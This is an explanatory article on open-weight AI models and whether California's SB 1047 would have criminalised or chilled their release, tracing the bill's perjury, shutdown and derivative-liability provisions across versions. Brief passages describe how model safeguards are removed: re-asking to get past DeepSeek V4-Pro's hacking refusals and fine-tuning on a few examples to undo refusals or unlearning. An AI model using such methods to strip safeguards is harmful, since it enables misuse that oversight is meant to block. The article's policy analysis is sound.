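# Do rules against AI catastrophe threaten open-weight models and university research?

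## What are open-weight models, and why do rules against AI catastrophe affect them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In recent years, legislators have written rules meant to stop AI from causing mass casualties or escaping human control. Critics say these rules would outlaw publishing weights, or scare developers and universities away from open work. They made this argument most forcefully in the summer of 2024, against a California bill called SB 1047. Much of the dispute arises because developers no longer control a model once they have released its weights.

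### Weights and what people do with them

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program turns a user's question into an answer through multiplication and addition, and the weights determine what the answer is. Training adjusts the weights. The final text of the California Legislature's disputed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the program has the model, even though nobody can simply read its knowledge off the list of numbers.

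Most people use only closed models, which stay on the computers of the developer or a host it has licensed. The company running the model can read a user's questions, refuse to answer them, close the account, or replace the model with a different one. A person who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't deal with such a company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, describes the practical benefits. An organisation can host the model privately, so that no data go back to the developer, and adapt it to its own tasks. It pays only for computing, and no provider can change or retire the model it uses.

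Researchers also need the weights themselves for some work on interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings), as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which is difficult with a closed service that changes without notice.

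There are several levels of access between a closed service and a free download, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks from least to most open. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application, while Anthropic lets programmers send requests to Claude 4 from their own software. OpenAI goes a little further with GPT-5 and lets customers adapt the model on OpenAI's terms. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 and R1. BLOOM is more open still, because its makers also released the training data and code, though with restrictions on use.

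"Open-source" refers to one of the most open kinds of release, and most models called open-source do not qualify. The Open Source Initiative's widely cited definition of open-source AI requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires the developer to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama does not qualify because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code.

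For safety rules, however, the weights matter more than the licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that a person needs the weights to repurpose a model, and that a developer can do little to enforce licence terms once someone has them. They cite allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence forbade. Both sides in the California debate used "open source" loosely and were usually arguing about open weights.

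### Compute, thresholds and fine-tuning

Engineers measure training by counting the calculations it takes. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total for the whole training run. For the largest models, it runs to figures such as 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. In a letter against SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) put the speed of an iPhone 14 at 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

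A FLOP threshold is the point on this scale above which a rule applies. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26, combined with a training cost above $100 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 carries "systemic risk", according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). These thresholds work like the weight limit above which a driver needs a lorry licence. An official can weigh a lorry without watching anyone drive it, and heavier vehicles are usually, but not always, more dangerous.

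Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold in roughly twenty months. The firm compared SB 1047 to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now cover a smartphone. The comparison is a little unfair because computing also gets cheaper, and the bill would not have covered a training run that exceeded 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million.

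Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A hospital might train a general model on a few thousand of its doctors' notes so that it drafts notes in the hospital's format. This changes the weights slightly and usually costs far less than the original training, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Developers have fine-tuned open models for legal drafting and for minority languages that large companies neglect. Someone can also fine-tune a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, so that it no longer tends to refuse them.

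### Why safety duties and open release collide

A company can detect criminals using its closed model to break into computer networks because their requests pass through its own servers. It can then ban the accounts, retrain the model to refuse such work and, if that fails, take the model offline. A developer that has published its model's weights can do none of this for copies already in circulation, and AISI describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

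Developers lose the ability to monitor use first, because they can't see what a model does on a private machine. Safeguards last only a little longer. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally. Withdrawal is the weakest power. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. A developer who issues a corrected version can't make anyone install it.

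Many safety rules nonetheless assume that the developer has all these powers. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights and so has an interest in open release, went through an existing risk framework stage by stage to see which parts would still work after a model's weights were published. Tse and colleagues, who wrote up the exercise, found that many of the framework's protocols assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. For models of intermediate risk, the framework relied on identity checks for users, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs, all of which require the developer to control users' access to the model.

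Rules unrelated to catastrophe can cause the same problem. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to ask for users' ages during account setup. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts at all. After open-source groups objected, legislators exempted systems whose licences let recipients copy, redistribute and modify them. Slater concludes that duties should depend on what an actor knows and controls. The episode also suggests that a mismatch between a rule and the people it covers can be a drafting fault that legislators can fix.

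How far that lesson applies to catastrophic risk depends on when a rule requires developers to act. Before publishing a model, a developer can test it and keep hazardous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues rate this filtering as ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Open release remains lawful and feasible under a rule that requires only such steps, but not under one that requires a developer to supervise every copy for years afterwards.

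Even a duty that ends when a model is released weighs more on developers of open models, so a rule can burden them unequally without mentioning openness. The developer of a closed model can test it with the filters and monitoring that customers will encounter, while the developer of an open model has to consider what a skilled and well-funded stranger could turn the weights into. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

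Advocates of safety rules accept most of these facts but reach the opposite conclusion. They say that if nobody can recall a model, the time to act is before release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate images of child sexual abuse, which the developer's terms forbade but did not prevent. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) argued that a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should set the acceptable level of risk.

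### The charge against SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to follow a written safety plan and to take reasonable care against harms on the scale of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Opponents made three different claims about the bill, often together. One was that it would make releasing a model a crime, or effectively ban it. Andreessen Horowitz warned of "criminal penalties", because developers would have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. According to GZERO Media, the start-up incubator Y Combinator said the bill's shutdown requirement, the so-called kill switch, would be a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". This claim is about what the bill says, so anyone can check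 it by reading the text.

Another claim was that developers would stop releasing weights even though the law allowed it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people give up a lawful activity because they fear liability or cannot tell what the law requires. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open software and models, compared the open developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that no customer will type a ransom note. A chilling effect is hard to observe because a model that a company decides not to publish leaves no public trace.

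The third claim was that the bill would harm university research. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that it would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold at the time. But students and professors depend on models that companies publish, so they would lose out if companies published less. She added that the bill would also cover universities if governments gave them the money to train models on an industrial scale.

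The people making these claims had little else in common. Mozilla and its co-signatories said they supported effective AI regulation and wanted the bill amended. Andreessen Horowitz invests in open-source AI companies. Meta, Microsoft and Google opposed the bill and each sent lawmakers a long letter about it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

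The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal" technology that society can absorb much as it absorbed the internet, make a broader version of the charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that any serious attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would require governments to restrict open-weight models, and might soon lead them to decide which research people can share. Because open models trail closed ones by months, Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to delay the spread only briefly. They would rather put the effort into defences such as better cybersecurity and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

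On the other side, Fortune (2024) listed Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters, along with the youth group Encode Justice and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Wiener said he favoured open models and had amended the bill to protect them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Bengio, whose article Wiener's office helped arrange, replied to Li that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made the same point to her in an open letter.

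Some of the disagreement was about provisions that later changed. Andreessen Horowitz, Li and Mozilla all wrote in the first days of August 2024, before the Legislature amended the bill and passed it. For example, the Legislature replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard, which both the investors and the open-source groups had attacked as vague, with "reasonable care".

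## Would SB 1047 have made releasing a model a crime?

No version of SB 1047 made it a crime to release a model. But for its first six months, the bill would have required developers to make certain statements about safety under penalty of perjury, the crime of knowingly lying in a sworn statement. The talk of jail came from this requirement. On 15 August 2024, two weeks before the Legislature passed the bill, an Assembly committee voted to remove it. Under the final text, the state could have acted against developers only through civil lawsuits.

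### What the critics said

Y Combinator wrote an open letter against the bill that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In a separate letter to Wiener, reproduced in part in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), Y Combinator warned that because of the perjury clause, AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, quotes another opponent's charge that a new state agency could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

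Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more careful than Y Combinator. In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, the firm wrote that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". It was warning about false statements, whereas Y Combinator was warning about bad predictions. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to publish a model, because developers can avoid lying but can't foresee everything a stranger might do with their weights.

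Andreessen Horowitz explained its warning of "criminal penalties" in its letter of 2 August. To its knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury, let alone before the products went on sale. Company officers would have to swear to matters of judgment, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause and how likely the safety plan was to fail. The firm feared that an officer could be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely but dire consequence. It predicted that lawyers would therefore tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. Start-ups and open-source projects, without the legal departments of large companies, would have to pay outside counsel to do this work.

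### What developers would have had to swear

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training a very large model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could rule this out made a "positive safety determination", which exempted it from most of the other duties. It then had to certify the basis for its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. The basis might be that the new model would score lower on the relevant tests than an existing model that plainly lacked such capabilities.

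Even under the first version of the bill, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train and release the model without swearing that it was harmless. The developer had to follow a safety plan, put reasonable safeguards in place, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

The clause was still badly designed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called it confusing to ask developers for this assessment before the model existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the arrangement as a "perpetual catch-22". The assessment was even harder for developers planning to publish weights, because it had to allow for changes made after training, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities.

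The introduced bill also said that the act "creates a new crime or infraction", but the Legislature's lawyers wrote in their summary that the crime was an expansion of perjury. Everything else in the bill's enforcement section was civil. The quoted words come from a sentence about reimbursement. California must reimburse local governments for certain costs that it imposes on them, but not for costs that come from changes to criminal law, and the sentence lists several kinds of change in order to claim that exception.

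LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the introduced bill to the enrolled one, the final text sent to the governor. They fall into five groups according to what they required developers to swear.

| Version | Statements under penalty of perjury | Verdict on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (introduced) | The basis for ruling out hazardous capabilities before training | Release was not a crime. Knowingly lying about the basis would have been. |
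| 20 March to 16 May | The same, and by April an annual certification that the developer was meeting its safety duties | Release was not a crime. Knowingly lying about compliance would also have been perjury. |
| 5 June | Both of these, and a certification after training with test results | Release was not a crime, but it set a deadline for a sworn filing. |
| 20 June and 3 July | Compliance with the safety duties, including an assessment of possible harms and remaining risk | Release was not a crime. An officer who knowingly lied in the certification would have committed perjury. |
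| 19 August, 22 August and 3 September (enrolled) | None | Release was not a crime, and the perjury clause was gone. |

The annual certification first appears with the perjury wording in the April text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification, so the personal risk fell on executives rather than the engineers who built or uploaded a model.

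The version that the California Legislature printed on 5 June tied release to criminal law more closely than any other. Publishing the weights would have been legal, but the developer had to file truthful, sworn test results no later than 30 days after making the model widely available. A developer that had claimed the exemption by honest mistake still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. Later in June, the Assembly committee abolished the exemption, along with the sworn prediction that developers had to make about a model that did not yet exist.

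### Could an honest mistake have been perjury?

On 1 July, while the perjury clause was still in the bill, Wiener (2024) rejected the jail claim in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, calling it "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, as on a tax return or driving licence application. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about how a model will perform or harms that the model goes on to cause.

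Brookings agreed with Wiener on the law. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person wilfully stated as true something they knew was false. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz accepted in a letter that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, adding only that the precise standard was wilfulness together with knowledge of the facts.

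That concession weakens the firm's own example. An officer who never thought of a particular disaster cannot have lied about it. One who considered it and left it out as far-fetched would also have had a good defence, because the certification covered harms the model might "reasonably" cause.

The firm's worry makes more sense in a closer case. Suppose a chief technology officer swears that the remaining risk is low, and investigators later find an email in which an engineer said the opposite. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer did not believe the sworn statement. But an investigation is expensive and frightening even for someone who is never charged, and a company's lawyers would consider that when advising it. Brookings reported that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause this way, though it also noted that perjury charges are rare and convictions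 rarer. It added that lying to the state about a safety plan meant to prevent mass casualties might well deserve criminal punishment.

Y Combinator's claim was therefore wrong under every version of the bill. The statement on a16z's website was roughly right until August, if "misrepresenting" means lying. a16z's letter was also right that the bill's text at the time carried a criminal penalty, but it exaggerated what an officer would have to do to incur one.

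The June text of SB 1047 allowed fines for violations that had hurt nobody, though it required harm or an imminent threat before a court could order a developer to delete a model. Wiener's letter, written when that text was current, was therefore also wrong in saying that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed. Critics who worried about lawsuits over paperwork had read the bill correctly.

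Open models took up a small part of the exchange. Besides defending the shutdown duty, Wiener pointed to an advisory council on open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on a new state board. Andreessen Horowitz replied that none of this protected anyone. It argued that the bill already set minimum rules for every covered model, so advice aimed at open models could only add to those rules, and that courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable. The firm had a point, since a board seat gives a group influence but doesn't exempt it from the rules. The thresholds that decided which models the bill covered protected open developers far more.

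### The amendment that removed the clause

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved a package of amendments on 15 August, and the Assembly wrote them into the bill on 19 August (LegiPlex, 2024). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the sworn certification became an unsworn "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General and that the bill imposed "no new criminal liability". The amendments also removed from the bill the Frontier Model Division, the agency that the "thoughtcrime" critic had imagined jailing researchers.

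Lying to the state would still have had consequences. Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply to the new statements, and Brookings described the result as California's standard civil liability for such lies. Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", including those of the open-source community, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

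Opposition continued after the criminal penalty was removed. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly, acknowledging the improvements but saying that substantial problems remained with the bill's structure. The Senate had passed the bill with the perjury clause in May, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

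### Which models the final bill covered

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to Newsom covered newly trained models that passed two thresholds: 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation, but the agency could not have lowered them.

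The first version of the bill had no minimum cost, and it also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, small developers could have reached that performance with far less money, and the bill would have covered them too. The June amendments prevented this by dropping the performance test and adding the $100 million minimum.

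Andreessen Horowitz argued that the thresholds would still cover start-ups, and noted that some had already raised more than $100 million from investors. But the bill's cost threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded "this threshold", among them Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. But the threshold it used, 3 × 10^25, applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10^26, and Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached it.

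The firm was right, however, that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, so anyone who downloaded an open model and spent less than that on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer. Calvin described the minimum as a protection for the open-source ecosystem because no agency could change it.

### What a violation could have cost

The final bill would have barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not require a licence or advance permission, so the developer would have made this judgment itself, and a court might have reviewed it later. A developer that got it wrong would have faced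 a civil suit by the Attorney General, not a criminal prosecution.

The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could not have exceeded 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The limit for later violations would have been 30 percent. These penalties would have applied only to violations from 2026 onwards.

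Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024, and assume it costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost about $139 million. *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the bill's first version, similarly estimates a cost of more than $100 million. At $139 million, a first penalty could be at most about $14 million, and a later one at most about $42 million.

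The result depends heavily on the price. At $3 an hour, the run would cost $208 million and the limit on a first penalty would rise to about $21 million. At $1.40 an hour, it would cost $97 million, so the bill would not have covered the model.

These figures are maximums. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported a minimum penalty of $10 million for a first violation, but the bill let a court award less. Because a covered model had to cost more than $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been roughly $10 million or more.

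The bill also allowed the Attorney General to recover compensation and punitive damages, with no limit on either. If someone used an unlawfully released model to cause a $500 million blackout, the compensation could have been many times the penalty. Wiener and Brookings pointed out that people harmed by a careless developer could already sue under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between software companies and their customers usually rule out such claims for purely financial losses. That is a reasonable argument about customers, but most victims of an attack on the power grid would have had no contract with the developer.

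The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The bill's condition about harm applied only to the civil penalty, which an injury short of a critical harm could also trigger, and the bill listed injunctions separately. It was therefore less restrictive than Brookings suggested when it wrote that the August changes, made at the request of the AI company Anthropic, prevented the Attorney General from suing until a critical harm had happened or was imminent. According to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Publishing a dangerous model's weights might meet that test, since nobody can recall them. An open developer was therefore more likely to face a court order blocking a release than prison.

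### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks after the perjury clause was removed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

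He did not mention open models, perjury or criminal penalties. He did warn against curtailing innovation, and the campaign over open source may have influenced him in ways he didn't write down. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors".

Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it overlooked smaller models that could be dangerous, would not have reassured many of the bill's open-source critics. The bill's high cost threshold exempted nearly everyone who publishes models. A law that also covered smaller models that seemed dangerous could have applied to some of those exempt developers.

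## Could a developer have complied with SB 1047 and still released its weights?

A developer could usually have complied and still released its weights. The final text allowed it to publish a covered model's weights if careful testing gave no strong reason to think they would help someone cause a catastrophe. Before publishing, the developer would have had to consider what other people might do with the weights, but it would not have had to control the copies they downloaded. If tests had shown that a model could help with mass murder in a way that existing tools could not, and that no safeguard would survive tampering, the developer could probably have sold access to the model but not released its weights.

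Earlier versions of the bill would have made it much harder for a developer to comply and still release weights, and several of the best-known letters against the bill were about those versions.

### Shutting down copies that nobody can recall

Under the April 2024 version of SB 1047, a developer without an exemption had to be capable of a "full shutdown" before it began training. That meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody or control "of a person", which the bill defined to include any individual or company. Read literally, this covered copies on strangers' laptops, which a developer cannot shut down after publishing the weights.

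Wiener said he had never intended this. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), he wrote on 20 May that the duty applied only while the original developer still had the model, and ended once the developer open-sourced it. He later complained that the phrase "kill switch" was misleading. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, had described the duty as "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch,'" so opponents had not invented the phrase.

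By 5 June, legislators had narrowed the definition to computers controlled by the original developer or by a company running a large computing cluster. They had also excluded models offered under licences that the licensor neither grants case by case nor negotiates separately. This wording describes ordinary open-source licences, which give everyone the same rights on the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. It also argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer could not foresee every use of a model, let alone block it.

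The staff analysis that quotes the Chamber's letter, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed a simpler definition of shutdown, which covered derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". This definition entered the bill on 20 June. The committee's staff explained that developers could put the off switch in the hardware that trained or ran a model, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

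On 1 July, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the amendment made his intention "crystal clear". The new definition was still not entirely clear, because it mentioned control only in the last of its three items: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives controlled by a developer. Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that developers therefore had to be able to shut down every covered model, whether they controlled it or not.

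A good answer to this was that the bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A downloaded copy therefore belonged under the last item, and the developer had to be able to stop it only if the developer controlled it. But readers had to combine two definitions to see this, and a company about to do something irreversible might reasonably want more certainty. Later in August, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the middle item as well.

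Andreessen Horowitz further objected that developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered by the shutdown duty, so they would have to build a kill switch into every model. It also said that hackers could exploit these switches like backdoors in encryption. The first objection is weak, since few companies spend $100 million on computing without planning it in advance. The second has some merit for any remote shutdown system, but it applies to closed services, not to weights the developer no longer controls.

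The rule might still have affected large users of open models. Under the final text, a company renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to be able to cut off the resources its customer was using, including those used to run a model. Someone running downloaded weights on that scale could have lost service in an emergency. But this duty would have fallen on the owner of the computers, not on whoever had published the weights.

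So the shutdown objection was right about the April text, arguable in July, and wrong by the time the bill passed. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which is known for its open image generator, pointed out that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. No developer could recall all those copies. But even Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, attributed the shutdown demand to "earlier drafts".

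The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the fullest defence of the amended bill in *Guide to SB 1047*. He wrote that open models had received a "free pass" from an important safety requirement. He wasn't pleased about this, because nobody would be able to shut down a released model if that became necessary.

### Responsibility for what others make of a model

A developer who doesn't have to shut down a modified copy of its model may still be held responsible for the harm that copy does. The April text defined a "derivative model" as any copy or modification of a model, no matter how much work someone else had put into it. A modified copy would have counted as a derivative even if someone else had spent more on further training than the original developer had spent on training.

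According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities would have had to install reasonable safeguards against anyone using its model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. It would also have had to place reasonable requirements on the people who built derivatives. A company selling access can write such requirements into its contracts, but an open developer could have imposed them only through its licence.

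Opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing models to reduce this liability, leaving nothing to build on for small firms that could not afford to train their own. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised to protect open-source developers from liability for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. Under the bill's 5 June text, a fine-tuned model did not count as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used in the original training.

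Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who used at least that much compute to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with responsibility for it. If they used less, the original developer remained responsible. For the smallest covered model, the threshold was 30 percent of the original training compute.

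The committee's staff doubted that this would work. They wrote that the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it, and that "it is not clear that this is possible."

To explain their doubt, they cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures that put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model of a given size, compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so 30 percent of GPT-4's training compute would correspond to 3.9 trillion tokens, nearly 20 million times the text needed to begin changing a model's behaviour.

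Fine-tuning on a hundred examples may be enough to weaken a model's refusals but will not teach it virology, while training on trillions of tokens could teach it a great deal. The original developer would have had to consider this whole range of changes without knowing what data a stranger might use. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027, once people knew more about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. That would have been little help to a company deciding in 2025 whether to release its weights.

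At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a rented chip, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million, so the compute threshold would at first have mattered more than the $10 million threshold that legislators added in August. Brooks complained that developers had to allow for $10 million of modification by sophisticated bad actors, but at those prices the actual figure was about four times as high. Mowshowitz expected computing to become so cheap by 2027 that the dollar threshold would matter more.

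The August drafting also seems to contain a mistake. Supporters and opponents both took the $10 million figure to mean that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes that cost less and the fine-tuner for those that cost more. But the enrolled bill also used that figure in its definition of a derivative. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was not a covered model, and the fine-tuning did not make it a derivative.

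| What someone does with the released weights | Status under the enrolled text | Who would have been responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an unmodified copy | Derivative | Original developer |
| Combines a copy with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes a copy for $10 million or less | Neither covered model nor derivative, read literally | Unclear, though most readers assumed the original developer |
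| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | The fine-tuner |

This would have been an odd result, because cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a model's safeguards. A court might have treated it as a drafting error. The court might also still have counted many cheap fine-tunes as derivatives because people nearly always run them with other software.

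Even on the literal reading, the gap would not have let a developer ignore cheap fine-tuning. Section 22603(a)(3) required every developer's safety plan to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost. The developer also had to take reasonable care that the covered model itself did not "materially enable" a critical harm, and a model that gives weapons advice after a $5,000 fine-tune arguably does. A developer could have used the gap as a defence in court, but releasing weights in reliance on it would have been reckless.

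Someone who made a derivative of a covered model was not a developer and owed none of the safety duties. Andreessen Horowitz misread the derivative rules in the other direction when it wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The rules helped hobbyists and start-ups, but they left the original developer responsible for modifications it had no part in.

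The final bill would have voided any contract term that shifted the original developer's liability under the act to another person in return for use of the developer's products. Open-source licences routinely disclaim responsibility for what users do, but such a clause would not have protected the developer from the Attorney General.

### When publishing would have been illegal

Under the final bill, the duties to shut down derivatives, protect them against misuse and tampering, and report safety incidents affecting them applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer." The duties that a developer had to meet before release had no such limit. It had to take reasonable care to put in place appropriate safeguards against critical harm from a covered model and its derivatives, and the derivatives included every unmodified copy held by someone else. So a developer did not have to supervise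 downloaded copies, but it did have to judge before release whether letting people download the model was safe.

Brooks objected that the bill required "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification, even though open release is meant to let others modify the model. Limiting this requirement to derivatives under the developer's control mostly answers the objection. Brooks also objected to the duty to help ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, back to the model. He compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. That would be absurd, but the bill required only reasonable care "to the extent reasonably possible", and Mowshowitz argued that perfect attribution was never the standard. The March version also required developers to make harms traceable to the user responsible. The final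 text dropped that requirement, which removed much of the reason to fear surveillance.

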